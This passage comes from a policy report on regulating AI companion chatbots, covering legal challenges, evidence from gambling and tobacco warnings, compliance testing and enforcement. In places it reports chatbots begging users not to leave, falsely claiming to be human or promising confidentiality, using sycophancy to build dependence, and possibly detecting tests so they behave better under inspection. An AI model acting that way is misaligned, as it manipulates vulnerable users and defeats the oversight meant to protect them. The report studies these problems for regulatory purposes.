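New York's list of forbidden features for minors looks vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, since much of it describes what a chatbot may not say. Its ban on sexually explicit content is the safest part. California's default time limits don't depend on content, but in February 2026 a federal judge blocked a Virginia law that set a default limit of one hour a day on social media for children under 16. California's required risk assessments could also be vulnerable. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked an earlier California law that made companies report on the risk of children seeing harmful material, because it forced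 them to give opinions on a contested subject.

Requirements to tell users they are talking to AI should survive legal challenges, since courts are fairly tolerant of laws that make sellers state plain, undisputed facts. Required warnings about harm are more vulnerable. In November 2025, a federal judge blocked Colorado's social media health warnings for minors (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025), and the state appealed. NetChoice (2026) then cited *Chiles* in its case against Minnesota's warnings. On 13 November 2026, it sued New York over a similar law, which Foster (2026) describes in *NetChoice Sues New York* as forcing websites to display state-scripted messages.

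Most of these rulings are preliminary. A judge who blocks a law at this stage has found that the challenger will probably win, and a higher court can still disagree.

### Canada and Europe

Canadian courts ask the same questions in a different order. In the Irwin Toy case, the company argued that Quebec's ban on advertising to children violated freedom of expression. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed that advertising is expression and that the ban restricted it. But the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms allows reasonable limits that a government can justify in a free and democratic society. The government must show that its aim is pressing, the rule serves that aim, the rule restricts expression as little as reasonably possible, and its benefits outweigh its harms.

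The court upheld the ban by three votes to two. It relied partly on the report that the American FTC's staff wrote when they gave up on their own rule. The evidence was strong for children aged 6 and under but weaker for those aged 7 to 12. The majority let Quebec protect the older children anyway, because a legislature weighing conflicting research may make a reasonable choice about where to draw the line. It refused to make legislatures choose "the least ambitious means to protect vulnerable groups".

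The US Supreme Court gave the games industry the benefit of the doubt in *Brown*, while the Supreme Court of Canada gave it to the legislature in *Irwin Toy*. A Canadian province could therefore defend a ban on chatbots saying "I missed you" with the evidence that exists now, as long as the choice was reasonable. But in 1995 the Canadian court struck down a national ban on tobacco advertising, by five to four, because the government had not shown that a narrower ban would fail.

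European courts also weigh free expression against other interests. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but allows restrictions that are set out in law and "necessary in a democratic society" for purposes such as protecting health or the rights of others. The European Court of Human Rights gives governments more freedom to restrict commercial speech than political speech. Whether a companion chatbot's plea counts as speech or design matters much less under this approach, because a judge who calls it speech can still uphold a proportionate rule. The proposed KIDS Act would face a similar test under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

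Political persuasion is the harder subject in Europe. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's ban on paid political advertising on television and radio, by nine votes to eight. The majority gave weight to the particular influence of broadcasting and to how carefully Parliament had examined the question. A government that wanted to stop parties from buying influence over a chatbot's answers could cite that case. The case would offer much less support for restricting a chatbot that argues for a carbon tax because a user asked it to.

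## Do warnings, breaks and time limits work?

Courts are more likely to accept a rule requiring a plain factual notice than almost any other rule about what a chatbot says, and state legislators have copied such rules from one another. Most of the evidence on whether such notices change behaviour comes from gambling, tobacco and video games, because hardly anyone has tested them on companion chatbots.

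### The reminders now required

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could otherwise think the chatbot was human, according to Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* (2026). They must also remind users they know to be minors every three hours. New York and Washington chose the same interval for long conversations, but Washington shortens it for minors, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026).

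| Place | Who gets the reminder | Message | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | All users | The companion is not human | Three hours |
| California | Known minors | Take a break; the chatbot is not human | Three hours |
| Washington, from January 2027 | All users | The chatbot is not human | Three hours, or one hour for minors |
| China | All users | Time spent | Two hours |

These intervals are long. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every evening spends 14 hours a week with it and never triggers New York's three-hour reminder. In California, a child who keeps to Adam's Law's default limit of one hour at a time never sees the three-hour reminder either.

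### Messages that interrupt a gambler

Pop-up messages on gambling machines are the closest equivalent that researchers have tested. *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 18 papers and found an average effect on behaviour of about half a standard deviation. This means that a typical gambler who saw the messages behaved more cautiously than about 69% of those who did not. Most of the studies took place in laboratories, and seven used university students. Only two followed people up afterwards, one for a week and the other for two weeks.

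A warning can have what statisticians call a moderate effect and still leave nearly everyone gambling. In a 2015 study by Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths, an online casino showed a message to people who had played 1,000 slot games in a row. A plain version stopped 0.67% of them. A fuller version, which added that few people play so long and that the chance of winning does not improve, stopped 1.39%. By a standard conversion, that doubling is an effect size of about 0.4, but more than 98% of the players carried on.

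In *Impact of Warning Pop-Up Messages on the Gambling Behavior, Craving, and Cognitions*, Caillon, Grall-Bronnec and colleagues (2021) aimed for a more realistic test by having people gamble on their favourite website with their own money. They interrupted them four times with a warning, a question about their own play or a blank box. The messages had little effect on the 58 people whose results they analysed, and irritated most of them. However, sports and horse-racing bettors who saw the questions spent less time gambling over the following two weeks. The researchers excluded people with severe gambling problems for ethical reasons, so the trial can't show whether the messages help those who most need them.

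### Warnings on cigarettes, medicines and television

Cigarette warnings have a better record, at least when they are hard to overlook. In a trial published in 2016, Noel Brewer and colleagues put either pictures of disease or the usual text warnings on the packs of 2,149 American smokers for four weeks. Of those who got the pictures, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% of those who got the text. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group had gone at least a week without smoking, compared with 3.8% of the text group. But a smaller, three-month trial by David Strong and colleagues found no change in how much people smoked. Smokers also see the warning every time they take out a cigarette, which is far more often than every three hours.

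A warning on a medicine can have a large effect because it also reaches the doctor. In 2003 and 2004 the FDA warned that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts in young people. Christine Lu and colleagues estimated in 2014 that antidepressant use among American adolescents then fell by about 31% relative to the earlier trend, while poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by about 22%. Other researchers disputed whether such poisonings are a good measure of suicide attempts. If Lu and colleagues were right, an accurate warning put some people off a treatment that was helping them. With a chatbot's warning, there is no doctor to act on it or weigh it against the user's needs.

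The evidence on telling young people about advertising is less encouraging. In a study published in 2017, Eva van Reijmersdal and colleagues showed 221 teenagers a television programme containing a paid brand placement, with or without a notice disclosing it. The notice helped the teenagers understand that the placement was meant to persuade them, but it did not make them like the brand any less, and it made them more likely to remember it.

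### Forced breaks

California's reminder tells a child to take a break but does not impose one. Norsk Tipping, Norway's state gambling company, imposes a break on its website after an hour of continuous play. In spring 2020 it varied the break at random among 21,129 players. *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2021) measured how long they stayed away after the break ended.

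| Forced break | Median extra time away | A quarter of the time, players stayed away at least |
|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 0.6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 40 minutes |

After a 90-second break, half the players were gambling again almost immediately. A 15-minute break was long enough for some of them to find something else to do. Telling players how much they had won or lost that day made no significant difference to how long they stayed away. A logout button lengthened the pause by about 24%, so making it easy to leave may be worthwhile.

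In the randomised experiment, longer breaks did not make people bet more when they returned. There was reason to fear they would, because in an earlier laboratory study of 141 students, those who had to wait longer reported a stronger craving to play. An earlier study of 7,190 players on Norwegian gambling terminals, summarised in *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, also found higher spending in the day after a 90-second break, but its comparison group had all stopped before the hour was up and may have been less keen gamblers. The randomised experiment is much better evidence, although it could not detect players who spent the break on another company's site.

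The chatbot reminders are very weak by these standards. Even the 90-second break, which achieved almost nothing, stopped people from playing while it lasted. A chatbot user can usually read the reminder and type the next message straight away.

### Limits people choose, and limits they can't refuse

Many gambling sites let customers limit their own deposits. Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019), in *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, tested whether prompting customers to set a limit would reduce their losses. A gambling company in Finland's Åland Islands randomly prompted some new customers to choose a deposit limit and left others to find the option themselves. Among the 4,328 who mainly played slots, 45% set a limit if the prompt came at registration, compared with 6.5% of those who got no prompt. Yet over 90 days, customers who got a prompt lost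 as much as those who didn't, and this was also true among the most active tenth.

Nearly half of the customers who set a limit at registration reached it at least once, so the limits did restrict some gambling. But customers could choose any amount, and could raise or remove the limit after a week's delay, as 31% of them did. They could also gamble elsewhere. A regulator who judged the scheme by how many people set a limit would therefore have overestimated its success.

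Compulsory limits look more effective. In May 2020 Finland cut the monthly loss limit on fast online games from €2,000 to €500 per customer. Marionneau, Selin and colleagues (2024), in *Availability restrictions and mandatory precommitment in land-based gambling*, analysed the state monopoly's weekly sales, indexed so that early 2019 equals 100. They estimated that the lower limit reduced total sales by 10 points, and that compulsory loss limits on physical slot machines, introduced in September 2021, reduced them by another 9.2. Sales of the fast online games rose again when the monthly limit went back up.

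Covid closures overlapped with these changes, so the exact figures are uncertain. The study also had no data from foreign gambling sites, the obvious alternative for frustrated gamblers. But one industry source estimated that foreign online casinos' revenue from Finland grew by about €65 million between 2019 and 2021. That is small compared with the nearly €700 million that the monopoly's machines outside casinos earned in 2019.

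Norway's experience is similar. *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* found that after the country removed its slot machines, some people moved to bingo halls and foreign websites, but far fewer than had given up the machines. Norsk Tipping later capped everyone's monthly losses. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* reports that very few of the 2,352 customers surveyed said they played elsewhere after reaching the cap. The same paper cites a warning that the gamblers at highest risk may be the ones who leave, and a survey of a company's own customers could easily miss them.

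Self-exclusion lets gamblers ask companies to bar them for a fixed period. Signing up is voluntary, but the decision is then binding. Sweden has one register for nearly all licensed gambling, which *Effects of a National Preventive Intervention Against Potential COVID-19–Related Gambling Problems* describes as a rare example of a nationwide service. The register does not cover unlicensed sites. In a 2020 survey by Anders Håkansson and Vera Henzel, 38% of Swedes who had excluded themselves said they had gambled anyway. It is hard to tell how much the register helped the others, because people who sign up have already decided to stop.

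A shared register would suit people who keep deleting and reinstalling a companion app, because it would let them bar themselves from every companion service for, say, six months. At present they can reinstall the app in a minute, when they feel loneliest. However, the register would also require the companies to know who their users are.

### Gaming curfews

The largest trial of time limits for minors has been in Chinese video games. From November 2019, China barred companies from letting under-18s play for more than an hour and a half a day, or three hours on public holidays, and from letting them play at all between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) examined seven billion hours of play from the 11 weeks before and after the change. The share of accounts playing heavily, defined as more than four hours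 a day on six days a week, rose slightly from 0.77% in a typical week to 0.88%. Many countries without a new law saw a similar or larger rise over the same weeks.

The study is enormous, but its data did not include players' ages. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If the share was similar in the study, a law that halved minors' play would have reduced total playing time by about 3%, and a modest rise among adults would have hidden the drop. Zendle and colleagues still think the most likely explanation is that the law was ineffective. Children could borrow an adult's account or use software that disguises their location. They could also switch to games from small companies that ignored the rules, and the data came mostly from small companies' games.

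Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*. They surveyed 459 rural adolescents over a year from September 2021, when China tightened the limit to one hour on Fridays, weekends and holidays. Weekly play fell from 3.5 hours to 2.6 among those who had scored as addicted to their phones at the start, and from 2.7 to 2.4 among the rest. But the study had no comparison group, the adolescents reported their own hours, and people with extreme scores tend to score closer to average the next time. Of the addicted group, 45% had no smartphone of their own, so they presumably played on somebody else's. Yang and colleagues note that minors tend to turn to short videos when they can't play games.

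South Korea barred online game companies from serving under-16s between midnight and 6 a.m. from 2011 until lawmakers abolished the rule in 2021. Yang and colleagues cite a finding that adolescents' internet use fell only in the first two years. Zendle and colleagues cite another study in which self-reported playing time did not fall. The law largely left out smartphone games, which became the main way teenagers played while it was in force.

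### Telling people that a machine wrote it

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI labels make messages less persuasive in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy, such as paying college athletes. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The arguments moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but its estimated effect compared with no label was only a tenth of a point, and the data ruled out a reduction of more than about two points.

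The label called the AI an expert, which may have offset some people's distrust. The study also used policies that few people hold firm views on, and participants read one message instead of having a conversation. Still, the result fits the experiments in which chatbots changed voters' minds after disclosing that they were chatbots.

Other studies do find a penalty for AI authorship. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-generated. In another, people thought the AI source was less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. People may give a machine's argument a lower rating and still end up agreeing with it.

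### Attached to something they know is a machine

Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) report in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* that users typically know their AI companion is not a real person and find the relationship meaningful anyway. This weakens the case for reminders that a companion is not human, which are based on the idea that people become attached because they forget. People respond socially to language almost automatically, and they can keep up a strong bond through letters or phone calls alone. A companion that remembers a user's bad week and asks about it still gives comfort after the user has read a notice that it is software.

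In an opinion paper in February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that knowing a chatbot is a machine can even increase people's attachment to it. They point out that people confide in a chatbot partly because it won't judge them or gossip about them, and that confiding makes people feel close. A reminder that it is a machine is also a reminder of why it is safe to confide, so it could strengthen the bond.

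Their more serious concern is that reminders could cause distress. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius said that reminding someone "who already feels isolated" that their one source of support isn't human may make them feel even more alone. Campos-Castillo added that a reminder might encourage a suicidal person to think of dying as a way to join the chatbot, an idea that one young person expressed in a final message. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) quotes an AI companion user who felt alone without any reminder, and was sad to be "venting to an AI because it feels like I have no one else".

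No published trial appears to have tested these reminders on users of AI companions, so it is unproven whether they help or do harm. Michigan State University (2026) reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to find out how reminders affect emotional dependence and what wording works best. A company could test this fairly easily where the law doesn't already fix the wording, by varying the message at random and comparing how its users fare.

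Disclosure still matters for people who mistake a chatbot for a person. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a 76-year-old man with cognitive problems had died after a fall on his way to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that had repeatedly told him it was real and given him an address. The chat carried a notice that AI had generated the messages. A ban on chatbots claiming to be human, like New York's for minors, would have dealt with the problem more directly than another notice.

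For everyone else, more information seems unlikely to achieve much. Eom and colleagues found that the long-term users they interviewed recognised risks in their AI companions but kept using them. They argue that usage warnings rely on users choosing to stop once informed, while the product gives them reasons to stay.

### Where users would go instead

The gambling evidence suggests that measures people can't dismiss have more effect than messages they can dismiss. It gives less support to default settings that people can change. The prompts in Åland led many more people to set a limit but didn't reduce their losses. Adam's Law also lets parents loosen its time limits, so those limits will probably matter most in families that don't change them.

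Any limit also has to cover the alternatives people would switch to. Adam's Law limits a child's time with each companion chatbot, so a child who has used up two hours on one app may be able to start again on another. A limit set on the phone could count time across all the apps, though it would miss a second phone or a parent's laptop. Finland and Norway had an advantage here, because in each country a state monopoly ran most legal gambling and knew who its customers were.

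A gambler who reaches a time limit on one site can find a similar game on another, but someone attached to a particular AI companion can't easily get the same character elsewhere. A time limit might therefore work better on the most attached users than on casual ones. The most attached users would also be the most upset by it, and some would be in the middle of a crisis when their time ran out. A compulsory limit needs an exception for users in crisis, so that the app doesn't cut off someone who is talking about suicide before it has put them in touch with a person.

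## Can compliance be tested and enforced?

A requirement that an app not cut off somebody who is talking about suicide protects people only if an outsider can check whether the app complies. Gambling laboratories can check a slot machine's compliance because it pays out by a fixed rule, whereas no such rule determines what a chatbot will say. An inspector can read the instructions the company gives the model, but has to hold conversations with it to learn how it responds to them.

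### What an inspector would examine

Chatbots' wording is partly random, so a companion chatbot may accept a user's goodbye one day and beg them to stay the next. An inspector who runs one test learns that a reply is possible but very little about how often it occurs. Repeating the test lets the inspector estimate the frequency, but it makes the inspection more expensive.

Personas and memory are harder to deal with because they make the product different for each user. An inspector with a new account gets replies from a chatbot that has no record of them, while a long-standing user gets replies that draw on a year of personal conversations. It would help if the company let inspectors load an invented history into the memory, but the model itself may also differ between users. Fraser and colleagues describe how OpenAI moves people to a less emotive model when its software detects severe distress.

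Test results go out of date when a model is updated. A company could give the regulator a digital signature for each version of the model and its instructions, as slot machine makers do, and keep old versions available for retesting. The regulator could tell from the signature that something had changed, but not whether the change mattered.

When harm builds up over weeks, each message may pass inspection on its own. Suppose a woman complains about her friends to an AI companion every evening. It sympathises each time, and after two months she has stopped seeing them. An inspector would have to compare messages across the two months, for example by counting how often the companion suggested ringing a friend in the first week and in the eighth. Even a drop in that count might not show harm, because the friends may have deserved her complaints.

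Companies might also cheat. In 2015 American regulators caught Volkswagen selling diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A chatbot company could similarly look for new accounts with suspiciously regular habits and make its chatbot behave better for them. This might happen even without the company intending it, because Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading language models can often detect when they are being tested. Inspectors therefore need records of real conversations as well as their own tests.

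### Three thousand conversations

Suppose a companion encourages self-harm in 1 of every 1,000 conversations. The chance that one conversation passes without it is 0.999, and the chance that *n* conversations in a row do is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, a tester needs that figure to fall to 5%:

0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

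A tester who stopped after 100 conversations would miss the behaviour about nine times out of ten.

A tester can fairly easily use software to play the user in 3,000 conversations, enough for a good chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, that rate means 10,000 dangerous conversations daily. If the company cut the rate to one in a million, there would still be about ten a day, but a tester would need some 3 million conversations to have a good chance of seeing one. When a failure is rare enough, a tester needs the company's own records to find out whether it still happens.

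The calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. Suppose instead that 1 in 100 conversations is with a person in crisis, and that the behaviour occurs in 1 in 10 of those and never in any others. The overall rate is still 1 in 1,000. A tester who plays only cheerful users will never find the behaviour, while one who plays a person in crisis needs only 29 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. Targeted tests are much better at finding dangers, but they can't give the overall rate unless the company reveals what share of its conversations are with people in crisis.

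A regulator also has to choose a pass mark. If one bad reply in 3,000 conversations meant failure, a chatbot that gives a bad reply in 1 of every 10,000 conversations would fail about a quarter of the time. That strictness may be acceptable in a test for encouraging suicide, but it would be harsh in a test for flattery. Grading adds errors too. If an automated grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, a test of 3,000 will produce about 30 false alarms. If the true rate of bad replies is 1 in 1,000, there will be about three real cases among them, and somebody will have to read every flagged conversation to tell which are real.

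### How researchers test chatbots now

The simplest method is a scripted persona, in which a person or a program plays a particular kind of user. De Freitas and colleagues used this method to audit goodbyes. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) recounts a test by two American consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America. Their testers talked to a Character.AI character that posed as a therapist and promised that "anything you share here stays just between you and me". State attorneys general later cited the exchange in court. One transcript is enough to prove that a chatbot made a false promise, so scripted tests work well for absolute bans.

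Benchmarks test many models with the same prompts. DarkBench, which Esben Kran and colleagues published in 2025, has 660 prompts designed to bring out six kinds of manipulative or harmful behaviour, including sycophancy and attempts to keep the user engaged. Other language models grade the answers. Across 14 models, the graders found such behaviour in 48% of cases. Benchmarks make models easy to compare, but most of a companion's influence comes after the first message, and a company can train its model on a published test.

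Tests can also simulate whole conversations. In 2025 Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues had one language model play the user while another talked to it, and looked for 14 humanlike behaviours, such as claiming feelings or building a relationship. Most of the behaviours first appeared only after several exchanges, so a test of single replies would have missed them. In a study with 1,101 people, the researchers confirmed that their measurements predicted how humanlike real users found a chatbot. Spiral-Bench, a test by the developer Sam Paech, runs 20-turn conversations with a simulated user who is open to strange ideas, and scores how far the chatbot encourages or resists those ideas. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

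Tests with simulated users can check whether a chatbot does something the law forbids, but not whether it harms people, because a simulated user cannot become lonelier or lose touch with friends. Compliance is therefore much easier to test when a law forbids particular conduct than when it forbids causing dependence, because testing for dependence would need trials with real users.

### Inspecting the app

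In their May 2026 evaluation, Rauh and colleagues inspected the apps themselves more than the conversations. They started with a list of over 130 companion apps and chose the five with the most users among those focused on customisable relationships. A researcher followed a script on a factory-reset phone and also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications arrived.

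Besides the misleading information already described, they found 100 cases in which the design steered the user's choices, such as a large "subscribe" button next to a tiny X. All five apps had default settings that cost the user time, money or privacy. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, and turning them off involved at least four settings on two screens. When told that the researcher planned to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character answered "Wait, please don't go!", while Linky's and Replika's characters asked why.

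The pairs of researchers who marked each recording disagreed on 8 of the 100 cases. They disagreed more often, on 11 of 89 cases, in an open category for tricks that the other questions had missed. One dispute was over whether a character's thanks for a purchase was manipulation or politeness. These disagreements remained after each pair had compared notes, so their first impressions probably differed more. Still, inspectors using this method could reliably check prices, buttons and notifications, which are also the features a state can most easily regulate without restricting speech.

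The method cannot show what an app is like after three months. The researchers changed few of the default settings and presented themselves as a man looking for a female character, so other users may see something different. They recorded the apps in November 2025, and some may have changed before the results came out.

### Which chatbots a law covers

Before testing anything, a regulator has to know which products the law covers. Tobey and colleagues compared twelve state laws on companion chatbots. Most cover only chatbots that seem human and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but the laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction".

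A narrow definition may miss the general assistants that most people use for company, while a broad one covers homework helpers because they reply in full sentences. Makers of homework helpers may then need a crisis protocol and special protections for minors. All the laws except Hawaii's have exceptions for business or other limited uses, so which products are covered depends heavily on how legislators word those exceptions.

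New York's 2025 companion law exempts tools "primarily designed and marketed for" purposes such as efficiency or research, while California's SB 243 exempts only systems "used only for" such purposes. Fraser and colleagues conclude that California's law appears to cover ChatGPT but that New York's might not. New York's newer law on minors clearly covers it. Under the companion law's wording, whether the law applies depends largely on how a company markets its product, much as a health app can avoid FDA regulation by not claiming to treat anyone. Under a strict reading of California's wording, an AI maths tutor could lose its exemption because one pupil started chatting to it about her day.

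Legislators can avoid some of this by basing duties on what a chatbot does. A ban on begging users to stay could cover every chatbot, since a homework helper that never begs would not have to change. Expensive duties such as audits need a narrower definition of the chatbots covered, or a minimum number of users.

### Australia's code and OpenAI's policy

Australia's code regulates the harmful content a service could produce, and so avoids the word "companion". Industry drafted the code, and the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, approved and enforces it. The code also covers pornography sites and file storage.

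| | Australia's code | New York's 2025 law | California's SB 243 | OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Industry, with the regulator's approval | Legislature | Legislature | The company |
| Main concern | Sexual, violent and self-harm material | Suicide risk and mistaking AI for a person | The same, with extra rules for minors | Distress and emotional reliance |
| Regular reports | To the eSafety Commissioner every year | None | To the state's suicide prevention office every year | Whatever the company publishes |
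| Enforcement | Fines of up to A$49.9 million | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | None |

Under the Australian code, qualified staff must assess the risk that a service will produce restricted material. A high-risk service must check users' ages. A medium-risk service must either check ages or reduce the risk, and must keep testing its safeguards. Companies must also handle complaints and employ people responsible for safety. Fraser and colleagues consider this the most balanced of the four approaches, though they disclose that one of them has an honorary advisory role with the eSafety Commissioner. They also note that the code barely covers harmful relationships. A companion chatbot that begs its user every night not to leave would probably comply, as long as it never mentions sex or suicide.

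OpenAI's policy has the most ambitious aims for users' relationships but is the hardest to enforce. The company tells its models to respect users' real-world relationships and treats emotional reliance on the chatbot as a safety problem. In October 2025 it reported that an updated model met its standard in 97% of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50% for the previous version. But OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and published the score. It also reported that clinicians reviewing answers about mental health agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so even an independent examiner would have trouble enforcing a precise pass mark.

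A company can also abandon a voluntary policy, or sell the product to a buyer that abandons it. After Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general warned the court that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits for minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

The company then planned a 1 December 2026 auction of the private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general opposed the plan. Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026) reports that a company formed one day earlier had bid $10 million, with no privacy limits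 on its use of the data. The records that would let an inspector find slow harm therefore also endanger the people in them, and a law that requires companies to keep such records should specify what happens to them in a bankruptcy.

### Eight states against OpenAI

American state attorneys general have begun suing chatbot companies without waiting for chatbot laws. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the eight states share the same lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical.

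The main claim is that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was not. To prove it, a state can compare the company's public statements with its internal documents, and doesn't have to establish how often ChatGPT gives a dangerous reply. The state also doesn't have to decide whether ChatGPT is a companion, because consumer law covers every product. Consumer law also gives voluntary policies some force, since a company can be liable for deception if it advertises a safeguard that doesn't exist.

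Some claims concern the product's design. According to the IAPP column, Arizona alleges that OpenAI hid that it used sycophancy and humanlike behaviour to make users dependent. Montana relies on a privacy law that requires a company to get consent before using a design feature to "significantly increase, sustain, or extend a minor's use" of a service. These claims will be harder to prove than a false statement. OpenAI will presumably say that any sycophancy was an accident of training.

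OpenAI replied that it has built protections for teenagers, who on average use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That average could still include a small group of teenagers who use it for hours. The states can use the lawsuits to demand the figures for that group, which outside testers cannot do. In a separate investigation by several states, New York has already subpoenaed OpenAI's documents on engagement, retention and minors (ConsumerAffairs, *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*).

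The states are asking for penalties, data deletion, and orders that could halt some testing of advanced AI until OpenAI adds safeguards. But lawsuits are slow, and nine state courts could reach different conclusions about the same chatbot. A settlement would bind only OpenAI. The company said it would rather work with states on rules for the whole industry, which is a fair point but also serves its own interests.

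### Users, auditors, app stores and payment firms

Private lawsuits don't depend on an attorney general's priorities. Oregon's law lets users claim $1,000 per violation from January 2027, and Washington's also lets them sue, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). A fixed sum helps people who can't prove a financial loss. It works best for violations that are easy to document, such as a missing notice, and may encourage lawyers to pursue those ahead of more serious harms that are harder to prove.

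California will require independent auditors, who can see a company's records before anyone is hurt. However, they need a clear standard to audit against, and the company usually pays them. An earlier AI law in New York City has had discouraging results. Since 2023, employers who use certain automated hiring tools have had to publish a bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered their software, so nobody could tell how many of the rest were breaking it.

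App stores can remove a product within hours, and China already requires them to check companion apps' safety assessments. Rauh and colleagues want stores elsewhere to protect consumers. But Apple and Google have little expertise in emotional dependence, and they take a share of many apps' subscription revenue. A store could reasonably check that an audit exists and that the age rating is accurate, and leave a regulator to assess the chatbot's behaviour.

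Payment firms can force websites to restrict content, but their pressure can also affect content they haven't objected to. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub in December 2020, after reports that it hosted videos of child abuse, and within days the site removed millions of videos from unverified users. In July 2025 the online games shop itch.io hid all its adult games from search because payment firms had objected to some of them. Companion apps that offer sexual role-play could face the same pressure. A card company can act faster than a court, but it doesn't have to hear the seller's side. It also has little power over an app funded by advertising.

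A specialist agency could develop its own tests and learn from one case to the next. The eSafety Commissioner is the closest example, and Fraser and colleagues warn that its close contact with industry could make it too sympathetic to the companies. In the United States, the FTC has the broadest powers but must also police most other consumer markets. It reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long, on the same day that the eight states sued.

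### Foreign apps and models that people run themselves

Many companion apps operate from abroad. Linky's terms tie disputes to Singapore and Nomi's to Maryland, which Rauh and colleagues consider incompatible with European consumers' rights. A regulator can fine a company with no local office or assets but may never collect the money. It has more success with the local businesses that the company depends on. In January 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot disappeared from Apple's and Google's app stores in Italy after the country's data protection authority questioned the Chinese company about its use of personal data. People who had already installed the app could still use it, but it was harder for new users to find. Making an app harder to find may be most of what a regulator can do to protect children.

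People can run a companion on their own computer, without an app store or a chatbot company, by downloading an open model and free software and writing a character description. Regulators can't see these companions. Australia's code addresses this by regulating the sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. These sites must handle complaints, report to the eSafety Commissioner and require their customers to follow Australian law. This can remove a model built to produce illegal material from the places where most people would look for it, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

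Self-run companions are probably a minor problem for now, because setting one up takes some skill and a fairly powerful computer. A lonely 13-year-old is much more likely to use an app. There is also less reason to regulate them, because nobody earns money from keeping the user talking, sells the conversations in a bankruptcy or withdraws the character without notice. The user can still become dependent or receive dangerous advice, with no company to notice a crisis. But to stop adults from talking to software on their own computers, the state would have to monitor what people do in private, which none of the four older regimes requires for a product that stays on legal sale.
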